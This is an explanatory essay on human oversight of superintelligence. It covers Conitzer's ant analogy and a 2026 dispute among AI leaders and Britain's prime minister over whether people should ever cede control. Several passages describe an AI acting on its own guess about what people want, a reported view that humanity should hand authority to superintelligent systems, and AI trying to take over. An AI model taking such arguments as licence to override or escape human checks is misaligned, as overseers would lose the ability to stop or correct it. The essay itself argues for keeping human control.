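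In the first memoir, the humans do only what ants can understand. They build bridges and kill anteaters with spears, but they never study disease, so they can't help when ants begin to die in large numbers. In the second, the humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed anteaters on enormous farms and release them next to the colonies in order to kill them. The ants couldn't have forbidden this in advance, because they have no concept of a farm.

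Later memoirs add restrictions that might prevent such a disaster. If the humans may only give information, they can tell the ants where food is but can't explain a fungus to them. If they may take only actions that ants would recognize, they can lead infected ants away from the colony but can't use an antifungal drug. Many colonies die in both cases. If the humans may do anything except alter the ant hill, they spread through the galaxy to protect the hill, and the ants never get the chance to leave Earth.

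In the last memoir, a council of humans tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood what humans understand. It decides that some ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light to watch other colonies develop faster, though the council's members disagree about this. Conitzer doubts that the question has an answer, because a creature that could understand it would no longer be much like an ant. If the council simply maximized the ants' pleasure instead, it would be following its own ideas about what is good for ants.

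Human oversight of a superintelligence faces a serious difficulty. If the superintelligence needed people's informed approval for every action, it could do only what they understood, and people might die as a result. If it acted instead on its own guess about what they wanted, it would avoid that risk, but people would no longer be checking it in any useful sense.

The analogy probably exaggerates the difficulty for most decisions. Ants can't consent to treatment, but a person who knows no chemistry can understand that a drug will probably save their life and has a 1% chance of damaging their liver. People often make reasonable choices about the consequences of things they couldn't do or fully explain. This works only if the explanation is honest and they can understand why the consequences matter to them.

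Conitzer considers the possibility that AI will not go far beyond what a talented person could learn with a lifetime of study, in which case people could still contribute to decisions. He finds this unlikely, and points out that people already struggle to understand quantum physics intuitively. He also suggests that aligning a true superintelligence may be "philosophy-complete", meaning that doing it really well would require solving all the other problems of philosophy. He doesn't think this makes the task hopeless, since computer scientists often find good approximate solutions to problems they can't solve exactly.

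### The dispute over human control in late 2026

In November 2026, AI companies argued in public about whether people should ever give up control to a superintelligence. Much of the dispute isn't about reliability. A useful test for each position is whether it would still make sense if everyone knew that the superintelligence made no errors of fact or value.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, to preserve individual agency and humanity's control over its future. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their warning that even a perfectly aligned AI, if vastly beyond our understanding, "may also be beyond our control." Under their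 proposal, a developer would have to show that its safeguards worked before passing each limit. According to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Altman would raise the limits as confidence in safety measures increased and as people became more capable.

The main reason for the limits is legitimacy, meaning people's right to govern themselves, together with the danger of losing control. Reliability affects how soon the limits could rise, but it isn't the reason for having them.

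The opposing view is harder to document. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority to superintelligent systems. The report relies on unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. The argument it describes is about reliability. On this view, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical once AI is demonstrably better than people at preventing disasters or curing diseases. Supporters compare this with letting self-driving cars replace human drivers once statistics show that the cars are safer.

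The comparison works well for decisions with an agreed measure of success. Nearly everyone wants fewer crashes, and we can count them. But a city can't decide from crash statistics alone whether to build a motorway through a neighborhood, and a perfect driving record wouldn't give an AI any special authority to make that decision.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the suggestion that he wanted to surrender human free will. He argued that greater efficiency or security never justifies giving up legitimacy or self-determination (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He distinguished between an AI that governs society and one that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a drug. Axios, which had published the original story, stood by it.

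Mills quotes earlier remarks by Amodei that mostly fit this distinction. Amodei said that in life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI, and also that people will want to stay in charge of many decisions even if they make worse choices. The first remark is about reliability and the second is about legitimacy. They conflict only where a decision is both life-critical and political, as in a war or an epidemic. Amodei also described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward, perhaps using values derived from people's. That role sounds more like governing than completing a task.

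For AI that builds its own successors, Amodei's argument is mainly about safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he calls for laws that set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and for outside testing and evaluators who work inside the companies. He opposes stopping development, partly because he thinks people can build AI safely. Castro reports that Amodei worries AI that builds new models too autonomously could advance faster than people can control or adapt to it. Landymore reports that Amodei announced Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. Because human supervision of this work is mainly meant to keep it safe, it could in principle become unnecessary if something else proved safer.

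Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, argued in a lecture that many people in the industry expect AI to take over government and business, not because they want it to but because they think it is inevitable. He called this expectation a "silent consensus" (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). People can predict a handover without giving a reason for one, so reports of what AI researchers expect are poor evidence of what they would choose.

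The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, took a firmer line on November 30, when he called for nations to agree that humans must always retain control over AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) adds that Britain's AI Security Institute sees "significant limitations" in current safety methods and has no reliable proof that they will work for more powerful systems. These limitations are a strong reason to keep human control now, but they don't justify keeping it permanently, because better methods might remove them. A permanent rule needs a reason that would still apply if that happened, such as people's right to govern themselves.

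Taken literally, Burnham's rule is also stricter than the advice from the off-switch game, in which a confident AI has no reason to wait. Under Burnham's rule, people always keep the power to stop a system, however confident it is. People will therefore sometimes stop a model that was right, and the model will have to let them. That drawback is reasonable to accept while nobody can reliably tell a model that is right from one that is confidently wrong or trying to take over.

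| Position | Main reason | If the AI were known to make no errors |
|---|---|---|
| Altman and Brockman | Legitimacy and safety from loss of control | People should still stay in control |
| Amodei, on governing society | Legitimacy | People should still govern |
| Amodei, on AI that builds AI | Safety from loss of control | The reason for slowing down would be much weaker |
| Some Anthropic employees, as reported | Reliability | The case for handing over authority would be stronger |
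| Burnham | Safety now, and probably legitimacy in the long run | People should still stay in control, if "always" is meant literally |

Most people who want permanent human control therefore don't claim that a superintelligence would go wrong without it, so evidence about how well AI makes decisions wouldn't prove or refute their view. They do have to explain how people could really control a system they can't follow, because a government that approves whatever its AI recommends has only the appearance of self-rule. Altman and Brockman's answer is to limit how far AI gets ahead of people. A gap small enough for people to understand what they were deciding would also give human checks a chance of working.
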